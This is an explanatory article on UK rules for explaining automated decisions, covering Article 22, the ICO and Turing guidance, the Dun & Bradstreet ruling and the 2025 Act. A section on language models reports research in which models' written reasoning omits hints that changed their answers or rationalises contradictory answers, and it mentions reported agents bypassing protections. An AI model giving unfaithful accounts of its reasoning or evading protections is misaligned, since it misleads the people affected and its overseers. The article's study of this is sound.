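# How the UK requires AI decisions to be explained: the ICO guidance, Article 22 and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025

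## Did UK law give people a right to an explanation before 2025?

UK data protection law governs how organisations use information about identifiable people, and it has special rules for important decisions that a computer makes alone. Suppose a woman applied online for a loan in 2020, and the lender's software rejected her without any employee looking at her application. She could demand to be told that a computer had made the decision and to be given some information about how the system worked. In most cases she could also make the lender have a person review the decision. Lawyers disagreed about whether she could demand the reasons for her own refusal. The EU's highest court didn't answer that question until February 2025, when UK courts no longer had to follow its rulings.

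The relevant law was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU regulation that took effect in May 2018 and applied in the UK until 31 December 2020. The UK GDPR, a domestic version with almost the same wording on automated decisions, then replaced it. The regulator was the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which the Information Commission replaced in 2026.

The main duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, which here is the lender. "Profiling" means using personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their finances, health or reliability. Credit scoring is the standard example. "Special category data" are sensitive kinds of personal data, including data on health, ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, which controllers may use only under stricter conditions.

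### What old Article 22 gave her

Until 5 February 2026, Article 22 ("old Article 22") gave people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing". The right covered decisions that had a legal effect on a person or affected them in a similarly significant way. The two examples in the GDPR's preamble are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment with no human intervention.

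Three Oxford researchers, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), pointed out that this wording was ambiguous. It could mean a prohibition, or only a right to object, in which case a controller could carry on until somebody complained. The ICO treated it as a prohibition. The ICO's *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling* told organisations that they could take such decisions only under one of the exceptions, of which there were three:

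- the decision was necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- domestic law required or authorised it, and that law also laid down suitable safeguards;
- the person had given explicit consent.

A lender would probably have relied on the contract exception, which required it to take "suitable measures" to protect the applicant. Under Article 22(3), these had to include at least the rights to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. The same minimum applied where she had consented. If the decision was based on special category data, the controller also needed either her explicit consent or a substantial public interest. Article 22 did not mention an explanation of the decision.

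Article 22 applied only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which excluded many decisions. Edwards and Veale observed in *Slave to the Algorithm* (2017) that the machine-learning systems with the greatest effect on people's lives usually advise a human decision-maker. Their example was the risk scores used in American criminal courts, which the news organisation ProPublica had criticised for racial bias in 2016. Those scores were at least nominally advisory, so a rule like Article 22 would not have covered them. To narrow this gap, European regulators' joint body, the Article 29 Working Party, wrote in draft guidelines in 2017 that token human involvement would not exempt a decision from the rule, and that the human overseer needed the authority and competence to change the decision.

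According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, Article 22 also excluded decisions that had no legal or similarly significant effect. For example, it restricted choosing which advertisements to show a customer only if the choice had such an effect on her.

### "Meaningful information" and a missing word

Articles 13 to 15 separately covered what controllers had to tell people. Article 13 applied when the controller collected data from the person, and Article 14 when it obtained the data elsewhere, for instance from a credit reference agency. Article 15 let the person ask for access at any time. Where Article 22 applied, all three required the controller, in the same words, to disclose that automated decision-making existed and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved", together with the significance and "envisaged consequences"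 of the processing for that person.

The GDPR mentions an explanation of a decision only in Recital 71, one of the numbered paragraphs in the preamble that set out the law's reasons and aims. The recital repeats the safeguards of Article 22(3) almost exactly and adds one more, the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment".

A recital cannot create a right by itself. The EU court said in a 1989 judgment, quoted by Wachter and colleagues, that a recital may help to interpret a legal rule but "cannot in itself constitute such a rule". The loan applicant therefore could not sue for a breach of Recital 71. She could only argue that a judge should use it to interpret a binding article, and she would have had to say which one.

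### The scholars' quarrel

The public argument started in 2016 with a short conference paper, in which Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman told a technical audience that the GDPR would create a "right to explanation" of algorithmic decisions. The press took up the phrase. Wachter and colleagues replied that the claim confused two kinds of explanation. A lender can explain its *system*, including the kinds of data it considers, the structure of its decision tree and the purpose of the score. It can also explain a *specific decision* by giving an applicant's score, the features that counted in her case and the weight of each. It can explain the system at any time, but it can explain a decision only after making it. The popular "right to explanation" meant reasons for a specific decision, and Wachter and colleagues argued that no binding provision required them.

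They noted that Article 22(3) does not contain the word "explanation", and the drafting history suggests that the omission was deliberate. In 2013 the European Parliament proposed binding text that included a right to an explanation of the decision. In 2014 the Council, which represents the member states, suggested moving the words to a non-binding recital, and the final law did so. Articles 13 and 14 require notice around the time the controller obtains the data, when there is normally no decision to explain, so on their reading these articles can only require information about the system.

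Article 15 was harder to reconcile with their argument, because the applicant can make her request the day after the refusal. They argued that the same words should mean the same thing in all three articles, and that "envisaged consequences" refers to the future. They conceded that the wording alone did not make this certain, so they also drew on the GDPR's predecessor, the 1995 Data Protection Directive. Most member states had limited the Directive's similar right of access to general information about the system.

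That last step is the weak one, and Selbst and Powles challenged it in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017). The GDPR requires *meaningful* information about the logic involved, where the Directive required "knowledge of the logic involved", so practice under the Directive is little guide to what "meaningful" adds. Selbst and Powles argued that the information must be meaningful to the person affected, who presumably has no technical training. As a practical test, they proposed that it must at least enable her to use her rights, including the right to contest the decision. An applicant who cannot tell why the lender refused her has little to contest, and she cannot judge whether she has a claim for discrimination. On this reading, Articles 13 to 15 already contain a right to explanation, whatever one calls it, and Recital 71 merely supports the interpretation.

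Selbst and Powles also denied that explaining a system can be separated from explaining its individual decisions. Most trained models are deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same output. With a full account of the model and the applicant's data, the lender could therefore work out her result before announcing any decision. This argument is weaker than it seems, because they accept that the GDPR does not require a complete account of the system, and a partial one, such as a list of features without their weights, may tell the applicant nothing about her own case. Their conclusion therefore depends on their practical test, that "meaningful" means "good enough to contest with". That test would require some information about the individual decision, but anyone who rejects it can keep the distinction that Wachter and colleagues drew.

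The regulators did not clearly take either side. The Working Party stated in its draft guidelines that a person can challenge a decision only if she fully understands how and on what basis the controller made it, which favours Selbst and Powles. But it also described Article 15 as providing general oversight "rather than a right to an explanation of a particular decision". Five years later, *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) still described the academic debate as "vivid". The ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, therefore wrote their 2020 guidance on explaining AI decisions while the question was open.

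### Would the right have been worth having?

Edwards and Veale thought the legal foundations for a right to an explanation were "shaky". Article 22's safeguards apply when its main protection no longer does, often because the person has consented, and they found it odd that she would gain an equally powerful right at that point. They found Article 15 more promising because its duty to inform applies "at least" to decisions under Article 22, which they took to leave room for decisions that are only partly automated. A year later, in *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), they still called the provisions a "strange mishmash of texts" that could not firmly be said to require an explanation.

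Edwards and Veale's larger doubt was whether explanations would help people in practice. People harmed by an algorithm often want something else. Mario Costeja González, who won the 2014 case that established the "right to be forgotten", wanted Google to stop listing an old newspaper page about a debt he had long since repaid, and had no apparent interest in why the search engine ranked it so high. Many harms also fall on groups, while data protection rights belong to individuals, most of whom lack the time, money and expertise to use what a controller tells them. Edwards and Veale called the belief that disclosure will put people in control a "transparency fallacy". They wanted more effort put into building better systems from the start and letting regulators and campaign groups examine whole systems.

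This is a strong argument against relying on explanations, but a weaker one against giving them. Edwards and Veale accepted that an explanation might help to overturn an automated refusal of credit, as in the loan applicant's case. They also saw promise in explanations that focus on one person's case, such as those showing which changes in her data would have changed the result.

Wachter and two co-authors developed that idea in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They repeated that the GDPR contained no binding right to explanation, then proposed a kind of explanation that does not depend on the model's internal workings. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that it would have approved her application if her income had been £3,000 higher. She would learn what counted against her without the lender having to disclose its model.

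### The ruling in Dun & Bradstreet Austria

In the case that reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), an Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a woman whom the judgment calls CK. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked how, the agency sent her a score that indicated very good credit and stated that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

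An Austrian court held in 2019 that the agency had not told CK enough. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that judgment, declined to do so, although the agency had given her no more information. CK sued again. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who concluded that she needed the data used, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also concluded that the agency should supply a list of scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check this information. The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required the agency to disclose.

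In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced for them. Its reasoning is similar to that of Selbst and Powles. The main purpose of the information is to let people express their view and contest the decision, and they cannot do either properly without understanding the reasons. The court used Recital 71 to help interpret Article 15, but the right itself comes from the article. The judgment largely refutes the claim that Article 15 covers only the system in general.

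The CJEU was more restrained about what an explanation must contain. Even if the processing is complex, the controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how they led to the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not suffice, because neither is concise and intelligible. For profiling like CK's, the judges suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the outcome. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and her co-authors had proposed while denying that the law required any.

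Dun & Bradstreet had also pleaded trade secrecy. The CJEU held that a controller raising this objection must show the disputed material to the regulator or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The GDPR does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret.

The ruling concerns decisions within Article 22, so a controller with a real human decision-maker can still argue that it owes no such explanation. For decisions within Article 22, the EU dispute is over, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the EU right "now has content".

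### What a UK court may do with it

The ruling does not bind UK courts because it came more than four years after the end of 2020. Under section 6 of the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018, UK courts are "not bound" by decisions the CJEU made after that date and can no longer refer questions to it. They "may have regard to" such decisions so far as they are relevant.

A UK judge with a case under the old law would have had good reason to follow *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The UK and EU texts both used the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" and gave the same rights to express a view and to contest the decision. UK courts have also continued to use EU case law on data protection. For example, the law firm Reed Smith describes a judgment that drew on CJEU authority in setting a "relatively high" standard for consent under the UK GDPR. But a judge could equally have preferred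 the narrower reading, which has support in the drafting history, and no UK court appears to have applied *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* yet. The loan applicant of 2020 therefore had an arguable claim to the reasons for her refusal, and the CJEU's ruling made that claim much stronger, though not certain to succeed.

Parliament changed the text before the courts resolved the point. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the old Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, and courts will have to start from the new articles in disputes about more recent decisions.

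## What does the 2020 guidance tell organisations to explain, and how?

While lawyers argued about whether the loan applicant could demand reasons, the government asked the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute (the Turing) to show organisations how to give them. The government's motive was partly economic. In October 2017 the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the technology executive Jérôme Pesenti published an independent review on growing the UK's AI industry. According to the ICO's *The basics of explaining AI*, the review proposed a framework for explaining AI decisions as one way to increase the use of AI. The government took up the proposal in April 2018 in its AI Sector Deal, an agreement to support the industry.

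The two bodies named the work Project ExplAIn. They published an interim report in June 2019 and planned to finish that autumn, but Mondaq's *ICO Publishes Draft Guidance On Explaining Decisions Made With AI* dates the draft to 2 December. The final version, *Explaining decisions made with AI* ("the 2020 guidance"), followed in May 2020. It covers both fully automated decisions and those in which AI assists a person, so it applies to many decisions that the old Article 22 did not.

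### What the citizens' juries chose

The ICO helped commission two citizens' juries to find out how much people value an explanation when having one means a less accurate decision. In a citizens' jury, members of the public hear expert evidence before answering a policy question. According to *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021), by van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, the organisers picked 36 people from 451 applicants to resemble the population of England. Each jury had 18 members and sat for five days in February 2019, one in Manchester and the other in Coventry.

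The jurors considered four kinds of decision and chose among three imaginary systems for each. The ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019) lists the systems' accuracy as 75%, 85% and 95%. A "full" explanation let someone trace the reasoning from start to end, while a "partial" one showed which factors mattered but not how.

| Decision | 75% accurate, full explanation | 85% accurate, partial explanation | 95% accurate, no explanation |
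|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching a kidney to a patient | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the health cases, jurors wanted a correct result quickly and thought patients could do little with the reasons for it. One group compared a transplant match to a lottery win, where nobody needs to know the order the balls came up. In the recruitment and criminal justice cases, jurors worried more about bias and wanted people to be able to challenge a decision or do better next time.

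The health votes were heavily one-sided, but the recruitment result is less reliable because Manchester's jurors split evenly among the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 chose the middle one. The design may also have favoured accuracy. The ICO acknowledged that the trade-off between accuracy and explanation could be false, since there are ways to explain highly accurate systems. It also acknowledged that its questions may have led jurors to think like the majority who would receive a correct decision. Some industry representatives it consulted doubted that jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined getting the wrong diagnosis.

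From these votes, van der Veer and colleagues concluded that a blanket right to an explanation might not serve people's interests, and that policymakers should consider separate rules for each field. But the votes give no reason to leave a decision unexplained when explaining it would not reduce accuracy. In the kidney case, 13 jurors thought an explanation very or fairly important, yet only three voted for a system that gave one, so at least ten valued an explanation but were unwilling to give up accuracy for it.

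The ICO and the Turing also held three roundtables with data scientists, executives and compliance staff. Some executives suspected that organisations used technical difficulty as an excuse when the real obstacle was cost. Because expectations differed so much between settings, the ICO proposed a list of explanation types for organisations to choose from.

### Six types of explanation

The guidance sets out four principles: be transparent, be accountable, consider context and reflect on impacts. The 2019 outline contained only the first three. Organisations should tell people beforehand that AI will play a part in a decision, make named staff responsible for explaining the decision, adapt the explanation to the setting, and consider from the start how the system could affect individuals and society.

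The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* then sets out six types of explanation. The last column below illustrates each type using the loan applicant.

| Type | What it covers | What the applicant might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons for the decision, in non-technical language | Her existing debts counted most against her |
| Responsibility | Who develops and runs the system, and whom to ask for a human review | Which team reviews refusals and how long it takes |
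| Data | What data the organisation used in the decision, and how | The lender used her form and a credit reference file |
| Fairness | Steps to prevent bias, and whether the person received equitable treatment | Whether a similar applicant of another ethnicity would have got the same answer |
| Safety and performance | Steps to make the system accurate, reliable, secure and robust | How often the model was wrong in testing |
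| Impact | How the organisation considered the effects on the person and on society | What the refusal means for her and what she can do next |

Each type has a "process-based" side, about how the organisation designed and ran the system, and an "outcome-based" side, about the particular decision. Only an outcome-based rationale explains to a loan applicant why the lender turned her down, and the lender could produce pages of process-based material on testing and governance without giving one. The guidance partly addresses this by recommending that organisations put rationale and responsibility first in most cases.

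Five contextual factors determine what else should come early: the domain (the sector or setting), the impact on the person, the kind of data, the urgency and the audience. The ICO's *What are the contextual factors?* describes domain as perhaps the most important. A patient who needs urgent treatment will probably want to know what the result means and whether the system is safe, so explanations of impact and safety come first. A loan decision uses data about a person's behaviour. She may be able to change that behaviour, and the data may conceal bias, which favours explanations of rationale, data and fairness. The ICO says there is "no hard and fast rule" for weighing impact, so organisations have a good deal of discretion.

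### From the model to the person

The practical part of the guidance consists of six tasks:

1. Select the explanations to prioritise, considering the domain, the use and the impact on the person.
2. Collect and prepare data with explanation in mind, for example by recording where it came from.
3. Build the system so that staff can extract the information they need for each type of explanation.
4. Translate the system's statistical results into reasons that people can easily understand.
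5. Train the staff who will use the results.
6. Build the explanation and present it.

For the third task, the ICO's *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information* advises organisations to use interpretable models where they can. A person can follow how these models work, as with a short decision tree or a regression with few factors. Organisations should avoid "black box" models, such as neural networks, whose workings people cannot follow, when they use social or demographic data, because of the risk of discrimination. The ICO also thinks standards of justification in lending largely require transparent models. It accepts that black boxes may be the most effective choice for classifying images or recognising speech, but an organisation should use one only after weighing the risks and finding tools that can explain the model's results well enough.

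The ICO adds that interpretable models can perform very well on carefully prepared data. When they do, organisations don't have to choose between accuracy and explainability, as the juries did. But a model labelled interpretable can still be hard to follow if, for example, it is a decision tree with thousands of branches.

### A worked case: the Smith family

*Explaining decisions made with AI* (Leslie and Briggs, 2021), a Turing workbook with the same title as the guidance, includes an exercise about a fictional family, the Smiths. A care worker has decided to take their child into care after interviewing the family and a neighbour and consulting a statistical model, and the parents ask why.

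The model is a logistic regression, which is an interpretable type of model. It multiplies each fact about the family by a fixed weight and adds the results to a constant. The formula 1/(1 + e^−z) converts the total, *z*, into a probability. Two earlier referrals to social services add 2.08 to the Smiths' total, and past use of those services adds 1.33. A parent's criminal record adds 0.41, and the family's benefits and work situation together add 0.94. Their income of £11,953 subtracts 2.39. With the smaller items and the constant, *z* is 2.24, which gives a probability of 90.36%. The model classifies any child above 50% as at risk.

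Even here, a care worker who relied on the workbook's chart of the eight most important features for the Smiths would misdescribe the calculation. The chart ranks features by weight, which is the effect of a single unit. It therefore puts past use of services above referrals, although the two referrals together added more. Income doesn't appear because its unit is one pound, which gives it too small a weight to make the list.

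"At risk" also needs explaining in plain terms. The model's developers defined it as the child being taken into care within six months of a referral, so the 90% is a prediction of what the authorities would do, based on past cases, and not a direct measure of danger to the child.

The parents say that the referrals came from a neighbour they had a personal dispute with, and that the criminal record dates from a political demonstration 20 years ago. Under the published weights, the probability falls to 54% without the two referrals, and to 44%, which is below the threshold, if the criminal record is also removed.

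Leslie and Briggs leave the wording of the answer to their readers. A letter that followed the guidance might read:

> After interviewing you and your neighbour, a care worker decided that your child should come into care. The care worker also used a computer model that compares families' records with past cases. It produced a high estimate, mainly because of two earlier referrals and your past use of our services. The criminal record, your work situation and your benefits raised it further. The model had no information about who made the referrals or what the conviction was for. In tests it was wrong in about one case in seven. You can ask our review team to look at the decision again.

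The letter would also have to explain how the care worker assessed the parents' account, because the guidance requires anyone who relies on an AI result to explain their own judgement. The ICO's *Translate the rationale of your system's results* gives a similar example. A model rejects a job candidate because it associates long unemployment with poor work, but she spent those years caring for her family full-time. The reviewer must ask whether it makes sense to apply that correlation to her.

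The ICO tells staff to pick out the correlations they think "reasonably explain the outcome". If a person really makes the decision, those may be the true reasons for it. But if the system has already decided alone, leaving out a correlation because it looks unreasonable would hide what the candidate needs to contest. The data scientists at the 2019 roundtable had raised a related worry about explanations that misrepresent the reasons to appease the person affected.

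### Do explanations of a black box reflect how it decided?

Staff cannot read the weights in a black box model as they can for the Smiths, so they need a supplementary tool to analyse the model from the outside. The ICO lists several.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanation) approximates the model's behaviour around one case. It makes many small changes to the applicant's data, records how the output changes and fits a simple model to the results. This simple model may be accurate for people much like her but useless for anyone else.

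SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) is a feature attribution method, meaning it divides a result among the facts that went into it. It starts with the gap between the applicant's score and the average score. To find how much of that gap is due to her income, it measures how the prediction changes when income is added to each possible combination of the other facts, then takes a weighted average of those changes.

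Other tools search for counterfactual explanations, such as the higher income in the earlier loan example.

Critics object that these accounts may not match what the model did. The 2022 paper *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* argues that different tools, or the same tool with different settings, can give different explanations of one decision, and that often nobody can establish which is right. A lender that wants to avoid a challenge can choose the explanation that suits it.

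The ICO concedes much of this. It describes the tools as often "imperfect approximations", warns that relying on them too heavily may mislead, and asks organisations to tell people about the limits. Its main answer is to avoid black boxes for social data, which is good advice for lending or recruitment but offers less to an applicant whose lender used one anyway. The ICO suggests that fidelity, meaning how closely the tool reproduces the model's behaviour, "may be a suitable primary goal", which is a weak demand on a company defending its own decision. Counterfactuals are better because a regulator with access to the model can enter the changed data and see whether the result changes, but the lender can still choose which of many true counterfactuals to disclose.

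### Language models and agents

The guidance also predates the wide use of language models, which generate text, and of agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Its technical chapter mostly describes models that turn inputs into a score or a category. An organisation that uses a language model to sift job applications may be tempted, as a shortcut, to ask the model to explain its output and send that explanation to the candidate.

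A 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, shows why that is unsafe. Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

Planted hints are artificial, and more natural tests have given lower figures. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) tested models on pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Sometimes a model gave the same answer to both and argued plausibly for each. The paper reports rates of such rationalisation of 13% for GPT-4o mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. These models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current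 ones. But a rejected candidate cannot tell from the text alone whether the explanation she was given is unfaithful.

Defenders of the guidance can argue that most of it doesn't depend on the type of model. An employer can still say who is responsible, what data it supplied and how the system performed in tests. It can also change one detail of an application, run the altered version repeatedly and see whether the outcome changes, which is better evidence than the model's own account. This argument holds for a single, well-defined decision.

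It works less well for agents. An agent may choose its own sources, so the employer can give a proper data explanation only if it has logged each step. The second task also assumes some control over how the training data was collected and prepared, which a company renting a general-purpose model doesn't have. The guidance tells buyers to put their questions to the vendor, but the answers may not be useful.

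The ICO has begun to look at the problem, opening a six-week call for evidence in October 2026, according to *ICO secures data protection changes from 10 AI developers, turns to agents* (Stan, 2026). It had also made enquiries about recent tests and deployments, including reported cases in which agents bypassed protections. Richard Nevinson, its director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". So organisations remain responsible, but they still need to know how to explain a decision that an agent reached over dozens of steps.

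### Who uses the guidance?

Organisations don't have to follow the 2020 guidance. The ICO describes it as good practice and says it is not a statutory code under the Data Protection Act 2018. An organisation that ignores it breaks the law only if it also breaches a legal duty, such as the duty in Articles 13 to 15 to give meaningful information.

There is little evidence of how organisations have used the guidance. In *Reflecting on the first year*, Hackston (2021) reported for the ICO on a consultation with 56 organisations that used personal data and AI to make decisions about customers. They found the guidance clear and useful, but some thought it too long, and others thought it suited large organisations better than small ones without technical staff. The ICO responded by producing a short summary and promising case studies. Hackston wrote that the guidance was having "a material impact"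 on the participants, but gave no figures for how many had changed their explanations, and the consultation did not include the people who receive them.

*Developing an explainability statement for an AI-enabled medical symptom checker* describes an "Explainability Statement" that the consultancy Best Practice AI worked on with a digital healthcare company and legal experts in response to the guidance. The statement explains in non-technical terms why the company uses AI, how it developed the system and how it handles bias. This is mostly process-based explanation, which a company can write once and publish for everyone. A user who wants to know why the symptom checker gave her a particular result needs a separate explanation.

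The ICO put the guidance under review after the 2025 Act became law on 19 June 2025, and the introductory page of *Explaining decisions made with AI* warns that the text may change. The ICO has since consulted on separate draft guidance about automated decisions. Much of the advice on choosing models and types of explanation could stay the same, because it never depended on the old Article 22.

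## Why did the government loosen Article 22, and what is now allowed?

The government first considered abolishing Article 22. In 2021 the prime minister, Boris Johnson, asked a taskforce led by the former Conservative leader Iain Duncan Smith to find rules that the UK could change after Brexit. According to Computer Weekly's *UK taskforce calls for cutting GDPR protections*, the taskforce complained that Article 22 made it "burdensome, costly and impractical" to automate routine processes, because organisations had to keep a separate manual process for people who opted out. It also said that the law often barred automated systems that outperformed people, but did not cover decisions that a person had reviewed, even if they were wrong, biased or impossible to explain.

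That last complaint is accurate, but it is a better argument for extending the protection to more kinds of decision than for removing it. The taskforce wanted the government to delete Article 22 and leave the ICO to issue guidance on fairness and transparency. If deletion was "too radical", it wanted the government to at least permit automated decision-making (ADM) and end human review.

### From deletion to safeguards

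In September 2021 the UK government opened a consultation, *Data: a new direction*, on a "pro-growth and innovation-friendly" data protection regime. The campaign group Open Rights Group reproduces the question about Article 22 in its response, *Removing the right to human review*. The government asked whether people agreed with removing the article and permitting automated decision-making wherever the controller had a lawful ground for using the data. These grounds, listed in Article 6 of the UK GDPR, include consent, a contract and the controller's "legitimate interests".

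The consultation drew 2,924 responses. The UK government's *Data: a new direction – government response* (2022) reports that the "vast majority" of those who answered the question on Article 22 opposed removing it. Respondents called human review a key safeguard, and were confused about how much human involvement took a decision outside the rule. The government dropped the plan to delete Article 22 and said it would instead recast it as "a right to specific safeguards, rather than as a general prohibition".

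The 2025 Act follows that compromise. It keeps human review, so organisations still need the manual process that the taskforce had complained about. But they no longer have to fit each system into one of the old exceptions, and they can automate decisions that fitted none of them.

The government deferred the question of explanations to a white paper on AI. That paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, appeared in March 2023 and set out five principles, including "appropriate transparency and explainability". Ministers asked existing regulators to apply the principles within their own fields and did not put them into law. For decisions based on personal data, this left explanations largely to the ICO, which had published its guidance three years earlier.

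The Conservative government proposed replacements for Article 22 in the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, which lapsed when Parliament closed for the 2024 general election. The new Labour government introduced a bill on 23 October 2024 that dropped some of the earlier proposals, including a duty on the ICO to consider ministers' opinions, but kept the new approach to automated decision-making. The government's summary of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* describes the result as "a more permissive framework" and lists simpler rules and innovation among the reasons for changing data protection law.

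The Act isn't a general AI law. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the companies developing the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 the government had not introduced a bill to do so.

### The new articles, step by step

Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* contains the new rules. Article 22A defines the decisions they cover as those taken without meaningful human involvement that have a legal or similarly significant effect. The old Article 22 also required such an effect. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The rules therefore probably still apply when an employee approves whatever a score recommends.

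For ordinary personal data, the articles contain no general ban. The controller needs a lawful ground, as it does for any use of personal data, but it no longer needs one of the three exceptions in the old Article 22.

**Article 22B** keeps two restrictions. One applies when a significant decision rests "entirely or partly" on special category data, so a single item of health data is enough to trigger it. The controller may then use ADM only in one of two situations:

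- the decision is based entirely on data that the person has explicitly consented to the controller using;
- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, or the law requires or authorises it, and in either case the use of the sensitive data is also necessary for reasons of substantial public interest.

The other restriction concerns "recognised legitimate interests", a lawful ground that the Act added to Article 6. A company relying on ordinary legitimate interests must weigh its interests against those of the person affected. With a recognised interest it can skip this step, because Parliament has already approved the purpose. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2574* (2025) lists examples such as national security, emergencies, preventing crime and safeguarding vulnerable people. Commercial purposes don't qualify, and public authorities cannot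 use this ground for their official tasks.

Article 22B bars automated decision-making if the decision-maker relies on a recognised legitimate interest for any part of the processing. A bank that wants software to close accounts on suspicion of fraud therefore can't cite crime prevention to avoid weighing its interests against the customer's. It can still rely on ordinary legitimate interests if it does that weighing and its interests outweigh the customer's.

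**Article 22C** requires safeguards for every significant decision made by ADM. The controller must give the person information about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

Article 22D lets ministers make regulations specifying when there is or is not meaningful human involvement, and which decisions do or do not have a similarly significant effect. They can also use regulations to add safeguards, set out how controllers must provide the existing ones, and rule that particular measures are inadequate. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations.

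### A letting agent rejects a tenant

Suppose a letting agent's software scores applicants for a flat out of 1,000, using their income, employment history and credit record, and rejects anyone below 600. A man scores 540 and is refused without any employee looking at his form. Losing the chance of a home is probably a "similarly significant" effect, although the agent might argue that losing one flat among many is not.

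Under the old Article 22, the agent needed an exception, and none fits well. No law requires a letting agent to reject people automatically. The agent could say that the decision was necessary for entering into a tenancy, but that is hard to argue if an employee could have read the twenty applications in an afternoon. It could ask for explicit consent, but consent must be freely given, and an applicant who will lose the flat by refusing has little freedom to refuse. The man could therefore argue that the agent should never have let software decide alone.

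Since 5 February 2026 he can no longer make that argument. The agent can rely on its legitimate interest in finding tenants who will pay, if that interest outweighs the effect on him. It must then provide the four safeguards, which include letting him ask for a person to review the refusal, explain that he has just started a better-paid job, and contest the result. The agent breaks the law if it offers no way to do these things. If he never uses the safeguards it offers, the automatic refusal stands and is probably lawful.

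Suppose the form also asks about long-term illness and the software deducts points for it. Article 22B then applies because the decision is based partly on health data. The contract route requires a substantial public interest, and a letting agent's wish for a reliable tenant is not one. The agent would therefore need the man's explicit consent, which on the Act's wording must cover all the data used in the decision, including his income and credit record.

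The consent condition is slightly stricter than the old law, which let a controller rely on the contract exception and get explicit consent only for the health data. The agent would now have to get valid consent to the use of all the data, remove the health question or have an employee make the decision. The employee would still need a legal basis for using the health data and would have to comply with discrimination law.

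The agent might instead buy a score from a tenant-referencing company and have an employee glance at it. EU law now covers some of these arrangements. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, describes a 2023 CJEU ruling that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the bank or landlord receiving it "draws strongly" on it. UK courts may consider that ruling but need not follow it. They could reach part of the same result through Article 22A by finding that the employee's glance was not meaningful involvement. The letting agent would then be responsible for the safeguards, but the company that produced the score might not be.

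### Different rules for the police and intelligence services

Police forces and other law enforcement bodies have parallel rules in sections 50A to 50D of the Data Protection Act 2018. These cover only decisions with an *adverse* legal effect or a similarly significant adverse effect. They allow a decision based on sensitive data if the law requires or authorises it, with no separate test of substantial public interest.

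The police also have an exemption from all four safeguards. If telling a suspect about an automated decision would alert him to an investigation, the force need not tell him, hear his side or let him contest the decision, as long as it reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The exemption can also be used to avoid harming the prevention or prosecution of crime, public security, national security or the rights of others.

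This is better than Article 22C in one respect, because the review happens without the suspect having to request it. But the reviewer may have only the police's information, and the suspect may never learn that there was anything to correct. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, raised the exemption in its *Opinion 27/2025 regarding the European Commission Draft Implementing Decision* (2025). The EDPB stressed the importance of meaningful human review and urged the Commission to examine the exemptions from such review more closely.

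The intelligence services are still subject to a general ban with exceptions, but the Act narrows it. A decision now counts as "entirely" automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. The ban apparently would not apply if an officer could have intervened but never looked at the decision, although Article 22A's rules would cover a company's decision made the same way.

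### Do the objections hold up?

Much of the campaigning took place in 2021 and 2022, when deleting Article 22 was still possible. In *Response to data law “reform” plans* (2022), the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch defended the right not to be subjected to purely automated decisions. Damen (2021) and other academics objected in *Data protection in post Brexit Britain* that the government was sacrificing citizens' rights "on the altar of 'innovation'". The government met part of this criticism by keeping human review, but it replaced the prohibition with safeguards, as it had announced in 2022. Open Rights Group's *ORG response to the DCMS policy paper* called restricting Article 22's protections "an inappropriate course of action".

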